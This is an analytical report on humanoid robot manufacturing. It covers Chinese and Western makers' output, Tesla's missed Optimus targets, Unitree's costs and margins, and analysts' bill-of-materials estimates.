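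Other makers draw on the supply chain for electric cars, which use many of the same kinds of parts, including motors, batteries, sensors and precision metal components. 中财网's *人形机器人中报爆发 宇树优必选订单翻倍放量* (2026) reports that one supplier, Changying Precision, delivered 860,000 humanoid parts in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Tuopu and Sanhua, which also supply carmakers, reported rapid growth in their robot businesses. Some of these suppliers' parts may have gone to foreign robot makers, so the figures are only a rough guide to Chinese output. According to the Committee of 100's industry report, as Tao and Zhang summarise it, the domestic supply chain covers everything from key chips to finished robots.

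### State money and public orders

The Chinese government began to promote humanoids before there was much of a market. In late 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for companies to produce them in batches by 2025. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced a venture fund intended to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan for advanced technologies, including AI that controls robots. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also backs humanoid development, and provinces have their own plans. Hainan, for instance, plans to develop robots for tourism and underwater work.

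Public bodies are also important customers. Corporate orders for humanoids in China exceeded 2 billion yuan in 2025, and many came from state-owned enterprises, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Chan cites. UBTECH alone announced deals worth more than 1.1 billion yuan that year, including installations at data-collection centres for robot training in Sichuan and Guangxi. Such contracts let makers order parts and hire staff before many private companies are ready to buy. They may also make demand look stronger than it is, because a data-collection centre can buy hundreds of robots without showing that any of them can do useful work.

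Unitree depends much less on sales to the state. Customers abroad provided 44% of its main business revenue in 2025, and its five largest customers together provided only 12% of total revenue. Direct subsidies also seem to have been small. "Other income", where Chinese companies usually record government grants, was 28 million yuan, or 1.7% of revenue. State support may have helped Unitree indirectly, through investors, suppliers and university budgets, but its growth is hard to attribute mainly to public orders, which are a more plausible explanation for UBTECH's growth.

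### Warnings of a bubble

On 27 November 2025, eight months after the NDRC announced the venture fund, Li Chao, a spokesperson for the agency, warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots. Li said that China had more than 150 makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and that near-identical products could crowd the market and leave less room for research.

The distribution of shipments supports Li's concern. Of the roughly 14,400 humanoids that Chinese makers shipped in 2025, about 11,800 came from AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH. That leaves about 2,600 for the other makers, an average of fewer than 20 each if there were 140 makers in total. Companies this small can survive on investors' money for a time, but sell too few robots to recover the cost of developing them.

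Investors have been very optimistic about Unitree, the leading company. It offered its shares in August 2026 at 150.80 yuan each, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. That valued the company at about 61 billion yuan, or 36 times its 2025 revenue. Global Times reports that the shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, implying a valuation of about 200 times revenue, and fell more than 18% on the second. Unitree is profitable, but UBTECH, Dobot and Rokae, the other three makers whose first-half results Yicai Global reviewed, all lost money.

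Robot makers have mostly answered doubts about the market by pointing to output and orders. AgiBot told Global Times in October 2026 that its figures proved it could manufacture robots steadily at scale and "deploy them effectively". Allan Zhang, the head of Matrix Robotics, said the company's customers included coffee chains and hotels. Production figures are weak evidence against Li's warning, since companies can also build many robots during a bubble. Repeat orders from private customers would be better evidence, but makers rarely publish them.

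Some people in the industry are more cautious. Chibo Tang of the investment firm Gobi Partners told Chan that robots still had so few uses that makers could not really move into mass production. Eric Guo, who runs the Shenzhen company AI² Robotics, also thought mass production was at a very early stage. Unitree acknowledged in its prospectus that most humanoids on the market were still in testing and that no everyday use had reached a large scale.

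Unitree's revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025 but by only 49% in the first half of 2026. The company attributed the slowdown to its larger starting base, cooling enthusiasm for the industry and fiercer competition, according to 香港中通社's *宇樹科技發布科創板上市公告書* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier.

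## Production by American and other Western makers

Makers outside China shipped about 600 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 by Smart Analytics Global's count, or about 1,250 by IDC's. Shipment counts understate Western production because Tesla, which has the largest plans of any Western maker, keeps most of its robots for testing and training. The companies publish few production figures.

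### Tesla's targets since 2021

Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021. Musk expected a prototype in 2022, and Tesla showed one walking in September of that year. The company then missed its production targets for 2023 and 2025.

In January 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would build several thousand robots that year, Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later he gave employees a target of 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026. Tesla later delayed the mass production it had planned for 2025, according to the investment platform Longport. Musk said that making dexterous hands and building a new supply chain were significant challenges. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped about 150 robots in 2025. Counterpoint's estimate is nearly 800, which is still less than a sixth of the 5,000 target.

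| Date of target | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Shown in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production to begin in 2023 | Only prototypes in 2023 |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | No deliveries to other companies by October 2026 |
| June 2024 | More than 1,000 robots at work in Tesla's plants in 2025 | About 150 robots shipped in 2025, by Omdia's estimate |
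| January 2025 | Several thousand robots in 2025 | As above |
| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Moved to about the end of 2027 |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | About 150 in 2025; several hundred a week in August 2026 |
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year to start by the end of 2026 | Early production under way by October 2026 |

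The October 2025 target comes from Dolphin Research's summary of that month's earnings call. Tesla has met it in the narrow sense that the line has started, but the line runs far below its designed rate.

The expected date for deliveries to other companies has slipped by two years. In April 2024, Musk expected them by about the end of 2025. In October 2026, he expected them around the end of 2027.

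### Output in 2026

Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and use their production space in Fremont, California, for Optimus. Executives warned that output would rise slowly at first, according to MarketBeat (2026). Production of the two car models ended in early May.

The best figures for 2026 come from a report by the technology news site The Information, which Lambert (2026) summarises in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, on the electric vehicle site Electrek. Tesla built a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter, during small-batch testing, and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for an automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

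If "several hundred" a week means 300 to 500, Tesla was building about 1,300 to 2,200 robots a month in August. AgiBot and Unitree were each building roughly 1,600 to 1,700 a month in 2026, so Tesla may have caught up with the two largest Chinese makers in monthly output. But this comparison relies on a single news report, and Tesla has not published a production figure.

At that pace, Tesla would have built another 5,000 to 9,000 robots between the start of August and the end of November. Even at 1,000 a week from 1 August, it would build only about 22,000 by New Year, so it cannot meet the target of 50,000 for 2026.

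Tesla has kept most of these robots. According to The Information's report, Tesla uses them mainly for testing, training and collecting data. The few that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. They are the third version of Optimus, and the version Tesla intends to sell must first pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

Tesla dates the start of production later than The Information does. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, describes the Fremont line as under construction, with production expected to start "soon". The October update reports that production has started. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) adds that Tesla called the robots now in production its first humanoids built to the quality standard for mass production. The company may therefore regard the robots it built in the summer as test units.

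### The Fremont and Texas lines

Tesla designed the Fremont line to build a million robots a year. That is almost twice the plant's installed capacity for the Model 3 and Model Y, which Tesla puts at more than 550,000 cars a year. Musk said on the October earnings call that the "vast majority" of the line was in place and that reaching full rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

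Tesla is more cautious in its written updates, which include a table of installed capacity by product and factory. *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Optimus lines in California and Texas without a capacity figure, and the July update gives none either. In October, Tesla changed the status of the Fremont line to "Early Ramp" but still gave no capacity, production rate or output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Tesla does publish expected capacity for some lines in early ramp, such as the 7 gigawatt-hours a year it gave in July for a battery-cell factory in Nevada.

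Reaching full rate within about a year would require exceptional growth. Suppose Tesla builds 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026 and 20,000 a week at the end of 2027. The doubling time would be

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln 20 ≈ 2.8 months

World shipments have recently doubled every six to eight months. A single company can grow faster than its industry for a while, as AgiBot did, but AgiBot started from about 1,300 robots in half a year. Tesla would have to add 19,000 robots a week, more than all makers together shipped in the whole third quarter of 2026.

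Tesla plans ten times as much capacity in Texas. Its Austin plant is to build 10 million fourth-version Optimus robots a year and make more of the parts itself, including some circuit boards, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, reported in September that most of the main steel frame was up and that workers were pouring concrete floors. The 10 million figure is a long-term plan with no published date for full production.

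### Why Tesla is behind

Musk and his engineers give several reasons for the delays, including the hand, which is one of the hardest hardware problems. On the October call, Musk said that the fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and that they cannot heal as skin does (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). An Optimus engineer also named custom gears whose reliability still worries the team. Musk said that Tesla must also make sure the rest of the robot does not wear out after a month of use.

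Some of these problems have already occurred in production. The Information described fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

The number of parts makes quality especially important. Optimus has about 10,000, and Musk expects the slowest part of the supply chain to set the pace of production. Suppose that one part in 10,000 is faulty and that faults occur independently. The share of robots with at least one faulty part would be

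1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Tesla would have to catch these faults in testing, or else repair most of its robots. At full production, the factory would also need about 200 million parts a week.

Most of those parts are new. On the July call, Musk said that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any earlier Tesla product (AllMind, 2026). When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, windscreens and mirrors from existing suppliers. For Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to develop suppliers or make parts itself. He expected output to follow an S-curve, growing slowly for a long time, then quickly, before levelling off.

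Musk's claim about suppliers is too broad. Chinese companies already make humanoid parts in large volumes, and Zhou describes Tesla looking to China's supply chain for mass production. The claim is more plausible for parts designed for Optimus, such as those in its hands. Tesla is also trying to build a more difficult product than the cheapest Chinese humanoids. Unitree, for example, sells the basic G1 without dexterous hands, so it can ship thousands without solving the problem that is delaying Tesla.

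Tesla is still changing parts of the design, so ordering tools and components for a million robots is risky. A new finger joint, for example, could make existing moulds and stock unusable. Musk cited the unfinished design as one reason the Fremont line would need at least a year to reach full rate.

Lack of money is a less likely explanation. Tesla held $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. In October it cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from July's figure of more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, but that budget also covers cars, batteries and computing.

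### Robots built to train other robots

Tesla also has not finished the AI that controls Optimus. Musk said in July that no humanoid could yet do general tasks, and that impressive demonstrations by other companies were scripted or remote-controlled. In October he said Tesla was still working through problems with its AI architecture. He promised to show a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed it to do.

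Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, because it has no fleet of robots comparable to its cars, which collect driving data from millions of journeys. On the July call, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the AI first learns from videos of people, including Tesla's factory workers, and from a smaller set of high-quality demonstrations. The robots then attempt tasks themselves, and the AI learns from their successes and failures, a method known as reinforcement learning.

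The Academy could take all of Tesla's output for months. Tesla would need 10 to 20 weeks to fill it at 1,000 robots a week, and between 20 weeks and more than a year at 300 to 500 a week. Tesla can raise production a great deal without finding an outside customer, so high output in early 2027 would be weak evidence of demand.

A shortage of AI chips could also hold back Optimus production at the rates planned for Fremont and Texas. Musk said in July that Tesla would not have enough chips to scale up Optimus without Terafab, a proposed chip factory. Tesla plans to put its next chip, AI5, into the robot from about April 2027. Chip supply cannot explain the missed targets of 2025, when Tesla built too few robots for it to matter much.

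In early December 2026, Musk said that Tesla could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, notes that Musk had given the same period in October and still did not say how many robots he meant. "Large-scale" could mean anything from a few thousand a week to the full 20,000. 易 reports that Tesla told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

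### Figure

Figure, a California start-up founded in 2022, has built fewer robots than Tesla but has been more open about its production. In March 2025 it announced a factory called BotQ, whose first line would be able to build 12,000 humanoids a year. Figure says it later went from making one robot a day to one an hour within 120 days. It launched the Figure 03 in October 2025 and completed the 1,000th in July 2026.

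The hourly rate is hard to convert into yearly output without knowing how long the line runs. A factory making one robot an hour would build about 8,800 a year if it ran around the clock and about 2,100 if it ran 40 hours a week. Both are below the capacity of 12,000 that Figure announced for the line. The size of the increase also depends on the line's hours, since one robot an hour is 24 times the earlier rate if the line runs day and night but only eight times if it runs eight hours a day.

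In November, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, listed the 1,000th robot among the company's achievements (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). If Figure had built one robot an hour since mid-July, it would have made between 1,600 and 3,700 by then, depending on its shifts. Adcock may have been citing a round number, or the line may not have sustained its fastest pace.

It is unclear how many of Figure's 1,000 robots have been delivered to customers. Its best-known customer is BMW, which tested the previous model, Figure 02, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That pilot involved a handful of robots, so BMW's order cannot account for much of the later output. Figure also needs robots for its own development, although it relies less than Tesla on a robot fleet for training data. Koetsier reports that Figure has collected 37.5 million videos from people in 112 countries.

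Figure has finished designing its next model, Figure 04. If it switches production to that model soon, output may drop while workers and suppliers adapt, and some of the first 1,000 robots may be retired early.

### Agility, 1X, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics

Agility Robotics was early to announce a humanoid factory and has some of the clearest commercial customers. In September 2023 it presented RoboFab, a factory in Salem, Oregon, where it planned to build hundreds of robots in the first year and eventually 10,000 a year. Omdia estimates that the company shipped about 150 robots in 2025, which is at the bottom of Denain and Rivière's range for the plant's output. Agility's robot, Digit, moves plastic crates in warehouses and factories. Customers include the logistics company GXO and Schaeffler, a German maker of car and machine parts.

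Agility's production is probably limited more by demand than by factory space. Its plant runs at 5% of its planned rate, and the company could hire more assembly workers if customers ordered thousands of robots. Agility's shares began trading on Nasdaq in early November 2026, so its accounts should soon show more clearly how many robots it sells or rents out.

1X, which began in Norway and is now based in California, is aiming mainly at households. It opened orders for its humanoid, Neo, in October 2025. 1X says its factory in Hayward, California, can build 10,000 robots in its first year, and the company plans to reach more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Buyers could reserve a Neo with a refundable $200 deposit, so early orders are a poor guide to final sales. 1X also has an agreement to supply up to 10,000 robots between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT,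 though they may buy far fewer.

In February 2025 Apptronik, based in Austin, Texas, agreed that Jabil, a large contract manufacturer, would build its humanoid, Apollo. Jabil would also try out new Apollos in its own factories, on jobs such as sorting and moving parts. Apptronik can use Jabil's existing factories and purchasing staff, so it does not have to build a plant before it has many orders. The companies did not announce a production volume, and trials of Apollo by Mercedes-Benz and GXO do not show how many robots Jabil could make or sell.

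Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker that Hyundai controls, presented the production version of its Atlas humanoid in January 2026. It had already committed all of that year's robots to Hyundai and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Hyundai plans to have a factory able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and to start using Atlas that year at its car plant near Savannah, Georgia. Lambert considers Boston Dynamics at least as far along as Tesla in developing its robot, despite Musk's claim that no competitor is close, but Boston Dynamics has not matched Tesla's reported output.

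Building a large factory is less risky with Hyundai as owner, customer and manufacturer. In April 2025, Hyundai said it would buy tens of thousands of robots from Boston Dynamics over the following years. The total includes other models, such as Spot and the mobile manipulator Stretch, so only some of the robots would be humanoids. The logistics group DHL, a large outside customer for Stretch, agreed in May 2025 to take 1,000 more robots from Boston Dynamics.

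### Announced and achieved output

Tesla and Figure are the only makers in the table with evidence of a sharp rise in production during 2026. Several of the other companies' targets are for 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call them missed.

| Maker | Announced output or capacity | Latest output figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 (announced March 2025) | About 150 shipped in 2025 (Omdia); several hundred built a week in August 2026 (The Information) |
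| Tesla, Fremont | Capacity of 1 million a year, with full rate at least a year away (October 2026) | Early production in October 2026, rate undisclosed |
| Tesla, Texas | Capacity of 10 million a year, no date for full production | None; plant under construction in September 2026 |
| Figure | Capacity of 12,000 a year (March 2025) | 1,000th Figure 03 built in July 2026 |
| Agility | Eventual capacity of 10,000 a year (September 2023) | About 150 shipped in 2025 (Omdia); 150 to 500 built a year (Denain and Rivière) |
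| 1X | 10,000 in the factory's first year; more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027 | Unknown |
| Apptronik and Jabil | No volume given (February 2025) | Unknown |
| Boston Dynamics and Hyundai | Capacity of 30,000 a year by 2028 (January 2026) | Unknown; all robots for 2026 committed by January |

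## What a humanoid robot costs to make and to buy

In 2025, Unitree spent an average of about 62,000 yuan ($9,000, at 6.9 yuan to the dollar) to make each humanoid and sold it for an average of 166,400 yuan ($24,100). Its accounts are the best evidence of what humanoids cost. Analysts who add up the prices of a humanoid's parts get much higher figures, from $30,000 to $150,000, mainly because they assume larger and stronger machines. Unitree's best-selling model, the G1, is the height of a child, and the basic version has no dexterous hands.

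### Unitree's accounts

Unitree took in 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, about 52% of its core revenue, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*. It sold 5,215 humanoids that year at an average price of 166,400 yuan. In 2023 it sold only five, all full-size H1s, at an average of 593,400 yuan.

The core business had a gross margin of 60.1% in 2025. If humanoids earned the same margin as Unitree's other products, the average one cost

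166,400 × (1 − 0.601) ≈ 66,000 yuan

to make, or about $9,600. Figures for humanoids alone give a slightly lower result. Cheng, in *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, reports from the draft prospectus of March 2026 that Unitree sold 3,551 humanoids between January and September 2025, at an average price of 167,600 yuan and a gross margin of 62.9%. That works out at a cost of 62,200 yuan each. The first estimate is higher because quadrupeds, with a margin of 55.5%, pull down the company's average.

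Both figures are manufacturing costs. Across Unitree's core business, materials made up 80% of manufacturing costs in those nine months, direct labour 8% and overheads 12%. If the same split applied to humanoids, the average one contained about 50,000 yuan ($7,200) of materials. The true figure was probably a little higher, because materials make up a larger share of the cost of humanoids than of Unitree's other products.

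Machinery adds almost nothing to the cost of a Unitree robot. Unitree (宇树科技 in its Chinese filings) spreads the cost of its machinery over ten years, so the machinery it owned at the end of 2025 cost it about 1.2 million yuan a year, or roughly 40 yuan for each robot it built.

Cheng attributes Unitree's low costs mostly to developing major components in-house, including motors, gear reducers, hands and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). A company that buys these parts also pays for its suppliers' profit. If a motor costs 700 yuan to make, a supplier with a 30% gross margin charges 1,000 yuan for it. Unitree's humanoids also share components with its quadrupeds, so it can spread development costs over far more robots than a company that makes only humanoids could.

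Unitree's gross margin has since narrowed, falling from 58.4% to 50.6% over the first three quarters of 2026, according to results it published on 28 October. Falling prices are a likely cause. Unitree's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.152 billion yuan, and Counterpoint estimates that it shipped just over 7,000 humanoids. If humanoids still brought in 52% of revenue, they sold for about 86,000 yuan ($12,400) each, half the 2025 average. IDC's lower estimate of 5,000 shipments would put the price at about 120,000 yuan. Either figure could be too low if humanoids' share of revenue has grown, but for the average price to stay at its 2025 level, humanoids would have to account for almost all of Unitree's revenue on Counterpoint's count, or 72% on IDC's.

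### Why the fall in price is a poor guide to future costs

Analysts often describe falling costs by a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a product drops each time cumulative output doubles. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales rose from 5 at the end of 2023 to 5,632 at the end of 2025, which is

log₂(5,632 / 5) ≈ 10.1 doublings

Meanwhile the average price fell to 28% of its 2023 level. The implied drop per doubling is

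1 − 0.28^(1/10.1) ≈ 12%

This describes prices, although it looks like a normal learning rate for a manufactured product. Figures in Unitree's draft prospectus show that the company's costs followed a different path.

| | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,700 | 167,600 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Manufacturing cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 82,300 | 62,200 |

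The price fell by 72% over this period and the production cost by only 15%. The same formula gives a learning rate of less than 2% for costs. Unitree had few competitors in 2023 and charged its first five customers about eight times what their robots cost to make, so it could cut prices steeply without cutting costs.

The 2023 cost is doubtful because it covers only five robots, and companies can record some parts for early machines as research spending. From 2024 to 2025, the cost per robot fell by 24% over 3.3 doublings, or 8% per doubling.

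Even that rate combines the effect of Unitree learning to make its robots more cheaply with the effect of a shift in sales toward the G1. Unitree launched the G1 in May 2024 at a starting price of 85,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. The G1 is smaller than the H1, so it needs less material and less powerful motors. As its share of sales grew, the average cost would have fallen even if Unitree had not learned to make either robot more cheaply. Separating the two effects would require each model's cost in each year, which Unitree's totals for humanoids do not give.

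Quadrupeds have a longer sales record than humanoids. Unitree sold 2,403 in 2022 at an average of 38,600 yuan, according to Gasgoo, and had sold more than 30,000 by September 2025, when the average price for the year was 27,200 yuan. The price therefore fell about 9% with each doubling of cumulative sales. Unit costs fell faster, from roughly 22,300 to 12,100 yuan, or 15% per doubling. Both rates would be higher if the count included quadrupeds sold before 2022, because cumulative sales would then have doubled fewer times. The mix of models changed here too, but 15% is probably a better guide than the humanoid figures to how fast Unitree can cut the cost of motors, gears and frames.

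A tenfold increase in cumulative output cuts costs by about 30% at a learning rate of 10%, and by about 42% at a rate of 15%.

### Analysts' bills of materials

Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid would cost about $35,000 by the end of 2025, and it describes the robot being priced more clearly than other estimates do. The robot has 16 rotary actuators, which turn joints, and 14 linear actuators, which push and pull. The rotary actuators use harmonic reducers and the linear ones use planetary roller screws, both expensive precision parts. Each hand has six degrees of freedom, or independent movements. The robot has one depth camera and one lidar, and its parts come from China wherever possible.

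They expect the bill to fall to between $13,000 and $17,000 in 2030–2035 as volumes grow and designs improve. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) repeats the $35,000 estimate for 2025 and forecasts less than $17,000 by 2030. Its yearly shipment forecasts add up to about 23,000 robots by the end of 2025 and 2.9 million by the end of 2030, or seven doublings. These figures imply a learning rate of about 10% per doubling, modest compared with Unitree's record on quadrupeds.

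The bank forecasts shipments of 90,000 robots in 2026, at least 50% more than makers are on course to ship. Lower shipments would raise its projected costs relatively little. If cumulative shipments by 2030 were only half the forecast, the same learning rate would give a bill of materials of about $19,000 instead of $17,000.

Morgan Stanley's cost estimates for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 depend on where the parts come from. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) describes an analysis, cited by the consultancy McKinsey, in which the parts cost roughly $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Trader Joe (2026), in *Humanoid Buy #2*, attributes nearly identical figures to Morgan Stanley. The robot is the same in both cases, so sourcing alone accounts for the $85,000 difference. The bank has also put the Optimus Gen 2 at about $55,000, presumably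 assuming mostly Chinese parts, since that is close to the lower figure.

The widest range comes from McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, which puts a typical bill of materials at $30,000 to $150,000. This range may be out of date. Du and Isayama (2024) gave the same one in January 2024, for robots of low to high specification, in the Goldman Sachs report *Humanoid Robot*. They had estimated $50,000 to $250,000 a year earlier and attributed the drop to cheaper components, a wider choice of suppliers and better manufacturing methods. If costs fell by 40% in one year, they probably changed in the next two.

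| Source | Robot | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Du and Isayama, January 2024 | Low to high specification | $30,000–150,000 |
| Bank of America Institute, April 2025 | 30 actuators, simple hands, mostly Chinese parts | $35,000 in 2025; $13,000–17,000 in 2030–2035 |
| Bank of America Institute, March 2026 | Pilot-stage robots | $90,000–100,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, for 2025 | Optimus Gen 2, Chinese suppliers | about $46,000 |
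| Morgan Stanley, for 2025 | Optimus Gen 2, no Chinese suppliers | about $131,000 |
| McKinsey | "Typical" humanoid | $30,000–150,000 |
| Unitree's accounts, January to September 2025 | Average of all models sold, mostly small | about $7,200 |

Apptronik is aiming for less than $50,000 for its Apollo, according to Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus*, which suggests that the parts still cost more than that.

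McKinsey describes a bill of materials below $20,000 as the industry's long-term goal. Unitree's small robots, which mostly go to laboratories, classrooms and stages, are already far below that. The goal remains distant for full-size robots that can do factory work.

### One bill, part by part

Actuators are the largest item in every published breakdown. McKinsey puts them at 40–60% of the bill of materials, followed by sensors at 10–20%, computers and controllers at 10–15%, and the frame and the battery at 5–10% each. Bank of America gives a single split for 2030, which the table applies to a $17,000 bill of materials.

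| Part | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear actuators | 27% | $4,600 |
| Rotary actuators | 24% | $4,100 |
| Dexterous hands | 19% | $3,200 |
| Control system, including the computer | 10% | $1,700 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 4% | $700 |
| Battery and power supply | 4% | $700 |
| Everything else | 12% | $2,000 |

If the 2030 robot has the same joints as the bank's 2025 design, each of its 14 linear actuators would cost about $330 and each of its 16 rotary actuators about $255. Each hand would cost $1,600. Including the hands, which contain many small motors and gears, the parts that produce movement make up about 70% of the bill of materials.

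The battery and computer account for little of the robot's cost. Both come from industries that already produce at enormous scale, and even if they were free, the robot would cost only about 14% less. Halving the price of actuators and hands would save 35%. Forecasts that humanoid prices will follow those of electric-car batteries or computer chips are therefore based on the wrong parts. Humanoid prices depend mainly on how cheaply factories can make precision gears, screws and motors.

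### Why one humanoid costs ten times as much as another

A robot's size and strength have a large effect on its cost. If a designer enlarged a 130 cm robot to 170 cm with the same materials and proportions, its volume and mass would grow with the cube of its height, by a factor of about 2.2. Its joints would need about 2.9 times the torque, or turning force, because they would support that extra mass on longer limbs. Designers save weight with hollow frames and lighter materials, but a full-size robot still needs stronger motors and gears, a bigger battery and a stiffer frame. These requirements are higher still for a robot that must lift boxes all day.

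UBTECH's full-size humanoids brought in an average of 760,000 yuan each in 2025, according to the company's accounts, and Cheng puts its overall gross margin at about 30%. If the humanoids earned that margin, they cost about 530,000 yuan ($77,000) each to make, more than eight times Unitree's average. This estimate is rough because the margin on humanoids may differ from that on UBTECH's educational robots and other products.

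A robot's hands can add as many moving parts as the rest of its body. The Bank of America estimate assumes six degrees of freedom per hand, which the bank's analysts say is enough for 60–70% of what human hands do. They found hand designs with 6 to 42, compared with 27 in a human hand. According to McKinsey, Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its third-generation hands. Hand actuators are much smaller than those in a hip or knee, so they don't triple the cost, but each one adds manufacturing, assembly and testing work. Comparing a basic G1 with Optimus on price alone leaves out most of these differences in the hands.

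Sourcing affects costs most for companies that want to avoid Chinese suppliers. Tesla and other Western makers can still buy from China, so the $131,000 estimate is best read as the cost of building a robot without Chinese parts at current volumes. That cost would fall if suppliers elsewhere received large orders.

Low volume is the most temporary of these causes. A company that builds a few dozen robots for a pilot pays for custom machining, short production runs and parts that suppliers have adapted from other industries. This is why Bank of America's figure for pilot-stage robots is almost three times its figure for a standard Chinese design. McKinsey describes a circular problem in which suppliers will not build dedicated production lines until orders are large, and orders will not grow much until parts are cheaper. Unitree avoided this problem by making its own parts and selling quadrupeds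 first.

### What buyers pay

Advertised prices vary even more than costs. 环球网's *宇树科技冲A前夕* reports that the price of a humanoid fell in 2025 from hundreds of thousands of yuan to less than 10,000, but those prices are for very different products. The cheapest models are small machines for homes and classrooms, and a robot that can carry crates for a company costs more than 10,000 yuan.

| Robot | Build | Price | Type of price |
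|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | Small, for households | under $1,600 | List price |
| Unitree R1 | Compact | 39,900 yuan ($5,800) | Starting price at launch, July 2025 |
| Unitree G1 | Medium | 85,000 yuan ($12,300) | Starting price in China, May 2024 |
| 1X Neo | For households | $20,000 | Price when orders opened, October 2025 |
| Unitree, all humanoids | Mostly medium | 166,400 yuan ($24,100) | Average selling price, 2025 |
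| UBTECH full-size humanoids | Full-size, for industry | 760,000 yuan ($109,000) | Average selling price, 2025 |

Robotics Press' *Unitree Robotics files for $610 million IPO as humanoid robot sales surge* puts the price of the G1 at about $16,000, nearly a third more than its starting price in China. The higher figure may be an export price.

Unitree's average selling price in 2025 was almost twice the starting price of its best-selling model. Some customers bought the larger H1, and others paid extra for versions of the G1 with hands, more computing power or access to the software. Starting prices therefore understate what a laboratory or factory will spend. They can also be very close to the cost of production. At 85,000 yuan, or about 75,000 without China's 13% value-added tax, a basic G1 would leave little profit if it cost as much to make as Unitree's average humanoid, though it presumably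 costs less.

Morgan Stanley expects the average price in China to stay well above these entry-level figures. The bank forecasts a Chinese market of $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports. With shipments rising from 50,000 to 446,000 over that period, the average price would fall from about $40,000 to $34,000 per robot. The price would drop only 16% while yearly shipments grow ninefold, which makes sense if buyers move from small robots to larger ones that can do work.

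Tesla has no list price for Optimus. Musk's goal is a production cost of about $20,000 once Tesla builds a million robots a year, and the price could be higher. Bank of America forecasts that a humanoid's parts will cost $17,000 in 2030. If parts made up 80% of manufacturing cost, as at Unitree, the total would be about $21,000, close to Musk's goal. But the bank assumes Chinese parts and simple hands, while Tesla wants some of the most complex hands in the industry and plans to build the robots in California and Texas. Morgan Stanley estimates that parts for the second-generation Optimus cost $46,000. Tesla would have to cut that by about 65% to meet Musk's goal after adding labour and overheads.

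### What a bill of materials leaves out

Unitree's average humanoid sold for more than three times the cost of its parts. The table shows roughly where the money went in the first nine months of 2025, assuming each expense took the same share of humanoid revenue as it did of the company's total revenue.

| Item | Yuan per robot |
|---|---|
| Parts and materials | 50,000 |
| Direct labour | 5,000 |
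| Factory overheads | 7,000 |
| Selling and advertising | 11,000 |
| Research and development | 13,000 |
| Administration, tax and profit | 82,000 |
| Average price | 168,000 |

By the third quarter of 2026, research took 19% of Unitree's revenue, up from under 8% in the first nine months of 2025. The company attributed the increase to AI models, computing power, research staff and new products. Over the first nine months of 2026, spending on research and sales rose by 327 million yuan while gross profit rose by 284 million yuan, and profit before one-off items fell by 19%. A parts list leaves out these costs, but buyers will have to pay for the software directly or indirectly, because a robot that cannot interpret its task is of little use in a factory.

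Warranty repairs are another cost. At the end of 2025, Unitree had set aside 22 million yuan for them, about 1.3% of the year's revenue. That share is small, but most of its customers use the robots for research, teaching and shows, and the same machines could fail far more often on factory shifts.

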